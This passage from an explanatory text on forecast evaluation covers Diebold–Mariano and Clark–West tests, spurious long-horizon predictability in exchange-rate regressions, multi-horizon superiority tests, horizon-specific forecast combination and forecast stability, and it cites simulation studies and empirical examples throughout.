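One newer "fixed-smoothing" method estimates V from more covariances, giving less weight to those at longer lags so that the estimate cannot be negative. It then uses larger critical values to allow for the uncertainty in that estimate. With 84 forecasts, a common rule sets the bandwidth to 12, which raises the 5 per cent critical value from 1.96 to about 2.39.

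In *ForeComp*, a paper on a software package for tests of forecast accuracy, Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of forecasts that were equally accurate by construction. One forecast was always zero and the other a rolling average. A test at the 5 per cent level should find a difference in 5 per cent of the simulations.

| Test | 1 step, 75 forecasts | 3 steps, 75 forecasts | 12 steps, 75 forecasts | 12 steps, 1,000 forecasts |
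|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold–Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% | 4.0% |
| Harvey–Leybourne–Newbold | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| More covariances, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| More covariances, fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |

With 75 forecasts made twelve steps ahead, the original test gives false positives about three times as often as it should. The 1997 correction removes less than half of the excess. Using more covariances helps only when combined with the larger critical values.

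The choice of test can change a published conclusion. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasters' estimates of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic was 2.79, which is clearly significant. The fixed-smoothing statistic was 2.26, which falls short of the critical value of about 2.64 for 40 forecasts. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing result when the methods disagree in a short sample.

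No correction can make up for having too few forecasts, however. In simulations where the forecasts differed in accuracy, the fixed-smoothing test at twelve steps ahead detected the difference only 7 per cent of the time with 75 forecasts, compared with 63 per cent with 1,000. These figures are adjusted for false alarms, so 7 per cent is barely better than the 5 per cent expected by chance. An insignificant result at twelve months therefore gives little reason to think that two forecasts are equally accurate.

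In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) point out that a poor benchmark can be wrong in the same direction for years, which makes the loss differential highly persistent and reduces the test's power. A good forecast may therefore find it harder to beat a bad benchmark significantly than to beat a decent one. In their example, an AR(1) for euro-area inflation was more accurate at short horizons than a constant forecast of 2 per cent or a rolling average, but not significantly so. If the persistence is stronger still, the test starts to produce significant differences between equally accurate forecasts. They suggest checking whether the loss differential behaves like a random walk before trusting the test.

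Significance, like skill, depends on the benchmark. Shin and Schor repeat an earlier study of professional forecasts of US output growth from 1985 to 2007. Four quarters ahead, the forecasters' RMSE was 26 per cent lower than that of the no-change forecast, a highly significant difference. It was only 2 per cent lower than that of an iterated autoregression, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

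### When the benchmark is a special case of the model

Two models are nested when one is a special case of the other, as the no-change model is of the AR(1). The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test can mislead when models are nested. If the benchmark is right, the two forecasts converge as the estimation sample grows, so the loss differential and its variance both shrink towards zero, and the test statistic need not follow a normal distribution.

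Suppose that the benchmark is right, that its error is e, and that the larger model moves the forecast by g. The model's error is then e − g, and its squared error is

(e − g)² = e² − 2eg + g²

Since the benchmark is right, g is only estimation noise, unrelated to e, so the middle term averages zero. The model's MSE is therefore higher than the benchmark's by the average of g². A model with useless extra parameters should lose, so a tie is some evidence that the parameters are useful.

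Clark and West proposed in 2007 to add g² back to the loss differential before testing it. The adjusted differential is

e² − (e − g)² + g² = 2eg

The test then checks whether the model's forecast tends to differ from the benchmark's in the right direction. Clark and West compare the statistic with one-sided normal critical values, which are approximately correct.

The Clark–West test measures something different from the ordinary test. In the earlier example with 120 months of data and φ = 0.97, the estimated AR(1) was slightly less accurate than the no-change forecast at one month, although an AR(1) with known parameters would have been more accurate. With enough forecasts, the Clark–West test would favour the AR(1) at that horizon. That result would be useful to an economist studying whether yields revert to a mean, but a bond trader who has to use the estimated model would be better off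 with the no-change forecast.

The trader could instead test whether the forecasts are equally accurate when estimation error is included. Quaedvlieg (2019) explains in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* that the Diebold–Mariano test can do this, even for nested models, if the parameters come from a rolling window or a single initial fit. This justification does not cover the expanding windows that Diebold and Li used.

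Breitung and Knüppel simulated how much nesting can matter. They compared AR(1) forecasts with the mean in a case where the AR(1) forecasts were slightly better one step ahead. With 50 forecasts, the ordinary test detected this advantage in only 12 per cent of simulations. Their own tests, designed for this comparison, detected it in up to 72 per cent, although the most sensitive ones also gave too many false alarms.

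### A warning from exchange rates

Economists have debated since the 1990s whether economic data predict exchange rates better at long horizons. Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, compared the dollar's rates against the Canadian dollar, Deutschmark, yen and Swiss franc with a "fundamental value" based on each country's money supply and output relative to those of the United States. With s for the logarithm of the exchange rate and f for the logarithm of its fundamental value, Mark estimated

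sₜ₊ₕ − sₜ = αₕ + βₕ(fₜ − sₜ) + error

at horizons of 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 quarters, using data from 1973 to 1991. A positive βₕ means that the exchange rate tends to move towards its fundamental value. The slope and the R² both rose with the horizon, and at the longer horizons the forecasts generally beat no change. The natural interpretation was that noise dominates exchange rates from quarter to quarter but fundamentals win in the end.

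Mark knew that the usual tests could mislead in a short sample, so he calculated critical values by simulation. But his simulations assumed that the gap between the exchange rate and its fundamental value keeps returning to an average. Berkowitz and Giorgianni (1996), in *Long-Horizon Exchange Rate Predictability*, asked what the same regressions would show if the two series were unrelated. They simulated an exchange rate that followed a random walk and an independent fundamental that followed an AR(1) with φ = 0.92. Each of their 1,000 trials had 76 quarters, like Mark's sample.

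| Horizon (quarters) | Median slope | Median R² | Median t-statistic | t-statistic exceeded in 5% of trials | Reported error relative to no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.027 | 1.49 | 3.12 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 0.185 | 0.100 | 2.00 | 5.17 | 0.938 |
| 8 | 0.361 | 0.198 | 2.57 | 7.17 | 0.888 |
| 12 | 0.515 | 0.284 | 3.15 | 8.86 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 0.644 | 0.360 | 3.48 | 9.97 | 0.796 |

The slope, R² and t-statistic all rise with the horizon, although there is nothing to predict. The t-statistics already include the usual correction for overlapping forecast periods, yet at sixteen quarters a researcher would need a value of almost 10, instead of the textbook 1.64, to limit false positives to 5 per cent.

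Part of the cause is persistence. Although a random walk has no fixed average, any finite sample of one has an average, and unusually high values in that sample tend to come before falls. The same bias makes an estimated φ too low. Because the gap f − s contains the exchange rate with a minus sign, in the regression the falls look like movement towards the fundamental value. The effect compounds over time, so if 4.6 per cent of the gap seems to close each quarter, 53 per cent would seem to close in sixteen quarters, not far below the simulated 64 per cent.

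Overlap then makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since 76 quarters contain fewer than five separate sixteen-quarter periods. Berkowitz and Giorgianni checked this using Jegadeesh's method, which avoids overlapping errors by regressing the change over a single quarter on the sum of past gaps. In the same simulations, the median R² stayed near 0.025 and the 5 per cent critical value near 3 at every horizon. Removing the overlap eliminated the rise with the horizon, but persistence still kept the critical value well above 1.64.

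The last column of the table is harder to believe. No forecast should beat a no-change forecast on a random walk, so a typical error 20 per cent lower is surprising in an out-of-sample test. The reported ratios are all within 0.02 of √(1 − R²), the ratio implied by the regression's in-sample fit. The simulated forecasts may therefore have used data from after the forecast date. The simulation is strong evidence about slopes and t-statistics, but it does not show that a genuine out-of-sample test would produce the same pattern.

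Out-of-sample tests on this much data have their own problem, which is that they cover few separate long-horizon periods. Berkowitz and Giorgianni followed Mark's procedure, which yields only 25 forecasts at a sixteen-quarter horizon. Those forecasts span 40 quarters, or two and a half separate four-year periods.

Berkowitz and Giorgianni applied Jegadeesh's method to real data for Mark's four currencies and found nothing significant at the 10 per cent level. The Deutschmark came close at sixteen quarters, with a t-statistic of 2.51 against a simulated critical value of 2.55. In the published version (2001), they concluded more carefully that the evidence for long-horizon predictability depends on what the simulations assume. It weakens if the critical values come from simulations in which the exchange rate does not tend to return to its fundamental value.

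Kilian (1999), in *Exchange rates and monetary fundamentals*, reached a similar conclusion with a new simulation method. Kilian found some evidence that the four exchange rates were predictable, but none that they were more predictable at longer horizons. A true long-run relation could still appear more clearly at long horizons if long-horizon tests were better at detecting it. In the working-paper version (1997), Kilian looked for such an advantage and found none in economically plausible cases, so false positives were the more likely explanation for the earlier results. Kilian also warned that the linear model used in all these simulations was probably wrong.

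Later studies disagree about whether long horizons help. Chen (2007), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals: Evidence from Long-horizon Regression Tests*, describes several. One used a century of data and found that simple monetary fundamentals failed to predict exchange rates for six of ten countries. Another, by Molodtsova and Papell, used the Clark–West test and found strong evidence of predictability at one month, some at six months and none beyond that, the reverse of Mark's pattern. Because the test adjusts for the error that parameter estimation adds to the model's forecasts, the one-month result does not necessarily mean that those forecasts had a lower MSE than a no-change forecast.

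Engel, Mark and West (2007) found that exchange-rate models forecast better at long horizons, especially when estimated on many countries together. Kilian and Taylor (2003), in *Why is it difficult to beat the random walk forecast of exchange rates?*, used a nonlinear model of how exchange rates return to equilibrium. They found strong evidence of predictability at two to three years but none at shorter horizons. Cheung, Chinn and Garcia-Pascual (2005) compared a wider set of models at 1, 4 and 20 quarters and found that combinations of model and currency that worked in one period often failed in another.

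Darvas and Schepp (2024), in *Exchange rates and fundamentals: Forecasting with long maturity forward rates*, use long-maturity forward rates in place of the unobserved expected future exchange rate and again claim to beat the random walk. Exchange rates may well be predictable over several years, but the rise in Mark's slopes and R² with the horizon is no longer good evidence of it, because unrelated series produce the same pattern.

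### Picking the best horizon

Researchers often test each horizon separately and highlight the significant results. With twelve independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent. Tests at neighbouring horizons are correlated, so the real chance is lower but still well above 5 per cent. A researcher who also uses the results to choose a model is likely to choose one that did well by chance.

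Quaedvlieg shows how much the choice of horizon can matter by comparing direct and iterated forecasts of Marcellino and colleagues' 170 economic series at every horizon from 2 to 24 months. With four lags, iterated forecasts were significantly better for almost half of the series at 19 months but only about 30 per cent at 20 months, a difference that nothing about the economy could plausibly explain.

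Quaedvlieg proposes testing all the horizons together and defines two kinds of superiority. Let μₕ be the expected loss differential at horizon h, positive when the model is better. A model has uniform superiority if it is better at every horizon:

the smallest of μ₁, …, μ_H is above 0

It has average superiority if it is better on a weighted average:

w₁μ₁ + … + w_H·μ_H is above 0, where the weights add up to 1

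The statistic for uniform superiority is the smallest of the Diebold–Mariano statistics. For average superiority, the researcher takes a weighted average of the loss differentials at each date and calculates a single Diebold–Mariano statistic for the resulting series.

The invented forecasts below cross between three and six months.

| Horizon (months) | Benchmark MSE | Model MSE | Loss differential | Differential as share of benchmark MSE | DM statistic |
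|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −20% | −1.8 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −7% | −0.7 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 12.5% | 1.9 |

Neither forecast is uniformly superior in this sample, and the model's statistic for that test is −1.8. The equally weighted average loss differential is 0.035, which favours the model, but the twelve-month result dominates this average because long-range errors are larger. If each differential is measured as a share of the benchmark's MSE, the average is −2.3 per cent, which favours the benchmark. Whether a model with a crossover is better on average therefore depends on how much its user cares about each horizon, which no test can determine.

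Quaedvlieg found that, when the test covered all the horizons, iterated forecasts had significant average superiority for 50 to 70 per cent of the 170 series and significant uniform superiority for about 20 per cent.

### A correction to the uniform test

The 20 per cent is probably far too high. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that Quaedvlieg's test for uniform superiority gives too many false positives. Quaedvlieg had calculated its critical values as if the two forecasts were equally accurate at every horizon. The smallest of many statistics is then usually negative, so the critical value is low and can be negative. A model could therefore pass despite doing worse than its rival at one horizon.

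But a model also lacks uniform superiority if it is much better at most horizons and only equal at one. Suppose there are two horizons with independent results. If the forecasts are equally accurate at both, each statistic exceeds 0.76 with a probability of 22 per cent, and both do so with a probability of 5 per cent, so a 5 per cent test uses 0.76 as its critical value. Now suppose the model is far better at twelve months and exactly equal at one month. The smaller statistic is almost always the one-month one, so the test would wrongly find uniform superiority in 22 per cent of samples instead of 5. With ten independent horizons and equality at only one, the figure would be 74 per cent.

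Real horizons are correlated, which reduces the problem, but false alarms still increased sharply with the number of horizons when Monschang and colleagues simulated correlated horizons. Quaedvlieg's own simulations had already shown some sign of this. When the model was worse at one step but better at two to twenty, it still passed the uniform test for superiority in up to 20 per cent of samples if the differences were small.

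The corrected test needs no simulation. A model passes at the 5 per cent level only if its Diebold–Mariano statistic is above 1.645 at every horizon. Monschang and colleagues, who published the test in the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* in January 2026, prove that this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 per cent in large samples. When they applied the new critical values to four series that Quaedvlieg had discussed in detail, the findings of uniform superiority disappeared, except for two series in tests that covered only the two-month horizon.

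The drawback of this reliability is that few models will pass. Monschang and colleagues acknowledge that the test often fails to rank forecasts. Diebold and Li's model, for example, tied with the benchmark at one month, so it is not uniformly superior over any range that includes that month. A researcher could instead test for uniform superiority from six to twelve months, as long as they chose that range before seeing the results.

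A model's relative accuracy may not improve with the horizon even if its win is significant at twelve months and its result is insignificant at one month, because the one-month test could have missed a real advantage. A more direct check is to express the loss differentials at both horizons as shares of the benchmark's MSE, subtract one from the other for the same target dates, and test whether the average difference is zero.

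### Levels, changes and a measure that covers both

Another problem with combining horizons is that the ranking of two forecasts can depend on how the researcher expresses the data. Clements and Hendry (1993) showed in *On the limitations of comparing mean square forecast errors* that a model can have the lower MSE for the level of a series but the higher MSE for its changes, even though a forecast of one implies a forecast of the other.

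Suppose two forecasters predict the level of a series one and two months ahead. Each forecaster's error in the implied forecast of the second month's change is their two-month error minus their one-month error.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| MSE for the level, 1 month | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MSE for the level, 2 months | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Covariance between the two errors | 1.0 | 0 |
| MSE for the second month's change | 1.0 | 2.8 |

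Forecasters A and B predict levels equally well at one month, and B does better at two. A predicts monthly changes much better because its errors at the two horizons mostly move together and cancel when one level is subtracted from the other. The MSE at each horizon doesn't measure this covariance.

Clements and Hendry proposed comparing forecasts by the determinant of the matrix of error variances and covariances across all horizons. With two horizons, this is the product of the two MSEs minus the square of the covariance. The determinant is 1.0 for A and 1.8 for B whether the researcher uses levels or changes, so A wins in both cases.

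The measure is difficult to use with long horizons and short samples. For twelve monthly horizons, the matrix has 78 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from seven years of data. The measure also produces a single score, so it cannot show where a crossover occurs. Someone who cares only about the level of a bond yield in a year has good reason to use the twelve-month MSE for the level.

### How far ahead a forecast carries information

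A model can beat the no-change forecast just by predicting the long-run average. Breitung and Knüppel's tests, which use the mean as the benchmark, can help detect this. The researcher starts at the shortest horizon and moves outwards until the test first fails to detect information beyond the mean. The last horizon before that is the estimate of how far ahead the forecasts are useful.

One version modifies the Diebold–Mariano statistic to deal with nesting. The other regresses the outcome on the forecast and checks whether the slope is positive, so it can find information in a forecast that is consistently too high or too low. The table gives the range and median across countries, in quarters, for the professional forecasts tested. Zero is the current quarter, and −1 means even the current-quarter forecast was uninformative.

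| Target | Modified Diebold–Mariano: range | Median | Regression: range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth | 1 to 3 | 1.5 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Annual inflation | 2 to 5 | 3 | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| Quarterly consumption growth | −1 to 3 | 0.5 | 0 to 5 | 3 |
| Quarterly change in the three-month interest rate | 0 to 3 | 2 | 0 to 6 | 2 |

The figures for inflation overstate how far ahead forecasters can see. An annual inflation rate for two quarters ahead includes price changes that have already happened, so even a forecaster with no insight into the future would beat the mean. Breitung and Knüppel therefore expected forecasts to beat the mean up to at least three quarters ahead, which is about what they found. In Japan, the figure rose to at least six quarters when they included periods in which the government had announced large sales tax changes, because forecasters knew about the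 changes well in advance.

The estimated limit is often too short. In one set of simulations, the data followed an AR(1) and the forecasts remained informative at least four steps ahead, but the tests detected this in only 1 to 3 per cent of cases, even with 100 forecasts. The most common estimate was one step. A model's twelve-month forecasts may therefore contain some information even if they fail the test. But if they fail it and beat only the no-change forecast, there is no good evidence that the model does more than predict the mean.

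## The risks of choosing a model on one horizon

Forecasters often choose a model based on its results at a single horizon. In *ModelRadar* (2025), the classical methods AutoETS and AutoTheta were the most accurate one step ahead, while the neural network AutoNHITS was the most accurate at the last step. *Forecasting with Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the same type of network was generally the best overall but beat classical methods only when forecasting more than one step ahead. Someone who needs forecasts for the next step would therefore choose badly by following the overall ranking.

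### Four mistakes

One mistake is to pick the model that forecasts best at twelve months and use it for one-month decisions. A trader who did this with the dynamic factor model for Thai inflation, betting on next month's figure, would have had an MSE 24 per cent above the benchmark's.

The opposite mistake is to reject a useful long-range model because of a one-month test. A forecaster who screened models only at one month would have had no reason to keep Diebold and Li's model, and would have missed its success at forecasting twelve months ahead in the 1990s.

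A researcher can also report only the horizon where the model won, sometimes without meaning to mislead. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, forecast airborne particles in the Spanish city of Elche from one to seven days ahead. They summarise each model by its "predictability horizon", the longest horizon at which it beats the no-change forecast. For XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, this was seven days. But its average skill was −0.19 at one day and −0.02 at three days, and clearly positive only from five days on. García Crespi and colleagues advise reading the summary alongside the skill at every horizon.

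The same study shows why a win in one period can mislead. When the researchers trained XGBoost once and tested it only on 2023, its skill was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon. The weaker results came from a rolling-origin test over 2020–2023, with the model refitted every month. García Crespi and colleagues attribute the difference to the single split, but the two tests also cover different years, and XGBoost may have performed unusually well in 2023. Either way, one year was a poor guide to the model's skill. Relying on one period was also misleading for bond yields, where the earlier result reversed after 2009.

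### The chance of picking the worse model

Suppose that one model really is better, and let r be its average loss differential divided by the standard deviation of the loss differential. With n independent periods, the average has a standard error of 1/√n in the same units. If it roughly follows a normal distribution, then

chance that the worse model looks better = Φ(−r√n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Seven years of monthly origins contain 84 separate one-month periods but only seven separate twelve-month ones.

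| True lead (r) | 7 independent periods | 84 independent periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | Less than 0.01% |

With r = 0.2, the forecaster picks the wrong model about 30 per cent of the time with seven periods and 3 per cent with 84. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 68 periods, or 68 years at a twelve-month horizon.

One-month results provide more data for choosing a model, but the better model's true lead is often smaller at that horizon. In the earlier AR(1) example with φ = 0.97 and known parameters, r is about 0.20 at twelve months and only 0.06 at one month. With seven years of data, the chance of picking the wrong model is roughly 30 per cent at either horizon, because the smaller lead at one month offsets the benefit of having twelve times as many periods.

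### Why the winner's lead is exaggerated

Even when the forecaster picks the better model, that model's measured lead is usually too large, because the forecaster doesn't pick it in samples where bad luck makes it lose. With r = 0.2 and seven periods, the better model's measured lead averages 0.39 standard deviations in the samples where it wins, nearly twice the true lead. With 84 periods, the average is 0.21.

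Searching over horizons can produce a lead of the same size even when neither model is more accurate. Suppose that two forecasts are equally accurate at four horizons, with seven independent periods at each and unrelated results across horizons. The best of the four results will favour the new model by 1.03 standard errors on average, which is again 0.39 standard deviations. Results at neighbouring horizons are correlated, which weakens the effect. If every pair of results has a correlation of 0.75, the average falls by half, to 0.19, which is still about as large as the real lead in the previous example. Joint tests across horizons protect against a false claim of significance, but they don't reduce the lead measured at the best horizon.

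The researcher has to measure the lead on data that played no part in the choice to get an unbiased figure. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reducing Multi-Horizon Photovoltaic Forecast Error through Tree-Anchored Expert Combination*, which forecasts solar power at two neighbouring installations in Nevada. They combined forecasts from a tree-based model and seven neural networks. They used one month of data to fit the weights, the next month to choose among versions, and the following two months only to decide whether to keep the chosen version or go back to the tree model alone. They then tested the result on the whole of 2016. They acknowledge that they had already looked at the 2016 data in earlier research, so even this test was not entirely independent.

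The main drawback is the amount of data needed. A solar power forecaster has thousands of four-hour periods to divide among the stages, but a bond forecaster with seven separate years would have almost nothing left for each one.

### Fixing the horizon and showing the whole curve

The simplest protection is to decide which horizon matters, and how to score errors there, before seeing any results. The decision that the forecast will inform usually determines these choices. Ma and colleagues point out that someone can wait until the last minute to decide whether to carry an umbrella, whereas the organiser of an outdoor event needs a rain forecast much further in advance. If a decision depends on several horizons, the forecaster can weight each one beforehand. The drawbacks are that there may be very little evidence at the chosen horizon, and that the result may not help someone with a different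 decision to make.

Publishing skill at every horizon helps those other users and makes selective reporting harder. It works best with two benchmarks, the no-change forecast and the historical mean. In Elche, a seasonal extension of ARIMA called SARIMA had positive average skill at all seven horizons, rising from 0.03 at one day to 0.20 at six days. Reversion to a mean could explain that rise, but García Crespi and colleagues had no historical-mean forecast to test this.

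A full curve does not choose a model, though, and a reader can still search it for a favourable point.

### Separate models and separate weights

If different models are best at different horizons, the forecaster could use a separate model for each. Each choice would then depend on the results at only one horizon, so the risk of picking the wrong model would be greatest at long horizons, which have the fewest independent periods.

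A less drastic option is to combine forecasts by taking a weighted average of several models' forecasts, with weights that vary by horizon. The no-change forecast might get the most weight at one month and a factor model the most at twelve. But the weights also have to be estimated, and errors in estimating them can cancel the benefit of combining.

Sun and colleagues forecast solar power at 16 horizons, from 15 minutes to four hours. One set of weights for all horizons has seven free coefficients, while separate weights for each horizon have 112. When they chose the weights to minimise absolute error, the shared set reduced the tree model's average absolute error by 3.21 per cent and the separate sets reduced it by 3.46 per cent, so the extra 105 coefficients improved the result by only 0.25 percentage points. When they minimised squared error instead, the shared set gave a reduction of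 1.21 per cent, while the separate sets failed the confirmation stage every time and gave none.

In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) combined many teams' forecasts of weekly cases in US states, giving more weight to teams with better recent records. Using separate weights for each horizon slightly improved the forecasts one and two weeks ahead but made those three and four weeks ahead slightly worse.

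Ray and colleagues suggest two reasons. Errors are larger at long range and dominate a shared score, so shared weights may favour teams that do well three or four weeks ahead. Separate weights correct this at short range, but at long range they leave too little data to learn from. If the weights depend on the past four weeks, only one week of four-week-ahead forecasts has known outcomes. Separate weights did less harm at long range when the training period was longer, which supports this explanation. Ray and colleagues thought that separate weights at short horizons and shared weights at long horizons might work best, but the gains were so small that they kept one set of weights for simplicity.

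### Letting the choice change over time

Forecasters can also change the weights as they learn which model is doing well. The most thorough recent test is *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, which combines forecasts from individual UK price records, a univariate benchmark and macroeconomic data at each horizon from 1 to 24 months. The forecasts from price records were less accurate than the benchmark before 2020 and mostly more accurate afterwards.

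It first uses a scan to decide whether to include a forecast in the combination. For the microdata forecast, the scan covers every run of 6 to 12 consecutive months between January 2007 and November 2024, at all 24 horizons. This gives 34,776 pairs of run and horizon from only 215 months of data. For each pair, the researchers add up the loss differentials and adjust the sum for the length of the run and, partly, for how variable the differentials are. They keep only the largest result.

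With so many combinations, the largest result would look impressive even if the microdata were useless, so the usual critical values do not apply. The researchers therefore simulate the search. They multiply the loss differentials' deviations from their average by random numbers centred on zero, then repeat the scan, and do this 4,999 times. The multiplication removes any consistent advantage but preserves the links between horizons. About 4 per cent of the simulated scans produced a maximum as large as the real one (p = 0.041), so the microdata forecast probably did beat the univariate one at some time and horizon. A test over the full sample found no significant advantage at any horizon (p = 0.152).

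To enter the combination, a forecast must beat each one already in it on either the scan or the full-sample test. Because each test uses the 5 per cent level and passing one is enough, the chance of beating a single forecast by luck can be as high as 10 per cent. The tests also include data up to 2024, so a forecaster in 2019 could not have used them to decide whether to include microdata.

The weights themselves use only past errors. They start out equal, and after each outcome the weight on each forecast changes as follows:

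new weight ∝ (0.98 × old weight + 0.02/3) × e^(−0.5 × absolute error)

The researchers then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Large errors reduce a forecast's weight. The 0.02 moves a little weight back towards equal shares every month, so a forecast that has done badly for years can recover.

Before 2020, the combination's average absolute error was 1.2 per cent higher than the univariate forecast's, averaged over the 24 horizons. After 2020, it was lower at every horizon, by 16 per cent on average. Much of that improvement came from the macroeconomic forecast. Adding the microdata to a combination of the other two lowered the error by only 2.9 per cent on average after 2020. Before 2020, adding the microdata had raised the error by 9 to 10 per cent at horizons of 22 to 24 months.

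The method adapts most slowly at long horizons, because the error of a 24-month forecast is not known for two years. Meanwhile, it keeps moving the weights towards equal shares. By the time it makes a new 24-month forecast, it has divided 38 per cent of the total weight equally among the three, compared with 2 per cent for a one-month forecast.

The effect appears in the results after 2020. At one month, the combination was more accurate than any of its members. At 23 months, its error was 0.457 percentage points, well below the univariate forecast's 0.706 but above the microdata forecast's 0.428 and the macroeconomic forecast's 0.411. The microdata forecast's advantage over the univariate forecast was greatest at around two years, but its average weight in the combination fell slightly at the longest horizons.

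### What switching does to the forecast path

Changing models with the horizon can also make a set of forecasts inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster uses a no-change forecast up to six months ahead and an AR(1) with φ = 0.97 from seven months on. A yield now stands at 6 per cent, and its mean is 4 per cent. The forecast is 6.00 per cent for each of the first six months and 5.62 per cent for the seventh. That is a fall of 0.38 points in one month, although the AR(1) predicts a fall of only 0.05 points between those months and the no-change model predicts none. A borrower who delayed a loan from the sixth month to the seventh because of this drop would be reacting to the change of model.

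The forecast for a given date can also jump. A month later, if the yield is still 6 per cent, the same target date is six months away, so its forecast rises from 5.62 to 6.00 per cent. The AR(1) alone would have raised it to 5.67.

*On Forecast Stability* (2023) calls consistency across the forecasts made from one origin "horizontal stability" and consistency between forecasts made for the same date from different origins "vertical stability". Switching models at a fixed horizon can reduce both. Fitting one method separately at each horizon can also make the forecast path jump, which *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) calls a "broken curve".

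Unstable forecasts can reduce profit even when they are accurate. Van Belle, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts*, simulated a seller who orders perishable stock three periods ahead and can change the order twice, at increasing cost. Two forecasters were equally accurate at every horizon, but one stayed on the same side of the true demand and gradually approached it, while the other switched sides with each update. When the seller acted on every update, the steadier forecasts led to 0.8 per cent more profit at a high selling price and 2.1 per cent more at a low one. When the seller waited until the last chance to order, profits were the same with either forecaster, but 7 to 20 per cent lower because late orders cost more.

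Smoother forecasts are not always better. Each of the steadier forecaster's revisions moved in the same direction as the one before, so the later revisions were predictable, and an optimal forecast would have included them from the start. Van Belle and colleagues quote a forecaster from the 1980s who deliberately smoothed forecasts because more accurate but jumpy ones would have driven customers crazy.

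An easy fix is to change the weights gradually. If the forecaster in the bond example moved from the no-change forecast to the AR(1) between months four and ten, the drop would be spread over half a year. Someone who needs a forecast for only one date at one horizon can ignore the problem.

### The case for one model throughout

Using one model at every horizon avoids these jumps, requires only one choice, and lets evidence from short horizons inform forecasts at long ones. It may also reduce estimation error. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues, 2026) trains a single neural network that takes the horizon as an input, so all horizons share its parameters. In the paper's noisiest simulations, estimation error added about 40 to 55 per cent less variance to this network's forecasts than to those of separate models.

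Wolff and colleagues also prove that their method has a lower estimation variance than separate models for the same number of parameters, under certain assumptions about the errors. The proof does not cover bias, and a shared model may be too rigid to fit every horizon well. Sharing parameters also does not require a network of this kind. An ordinary one-step model, iterated forward, had the lowest total error when the simulated series came from a linear autoregression and the noise was high.

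However, a single model can be a poor compromise if it gets the dynamics wrong. The Thai factor model's 24 per cent higher MSE at one month is a lot of accuracy to give up for the sake of consistency. Diebold and Li's model would have given up less, since its one-month MSE was at worst 12 per cent above that of the no-change forecast, and that was for five-year yields. A forecaster interested mainly in the year ahead could reasonably have accepted that loss, but a trader who held five-year bonds for a month at a time could not.

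Sometimes a forecaster can avoid switching models between horizons by finding one that is more accurate at all of them. In Elche, XGBoost was less accurate than the no-change forecast at one day ahead but more accurate at seven. SARIMA was more accurate than both at all seven horizons, so there was no need to switch.
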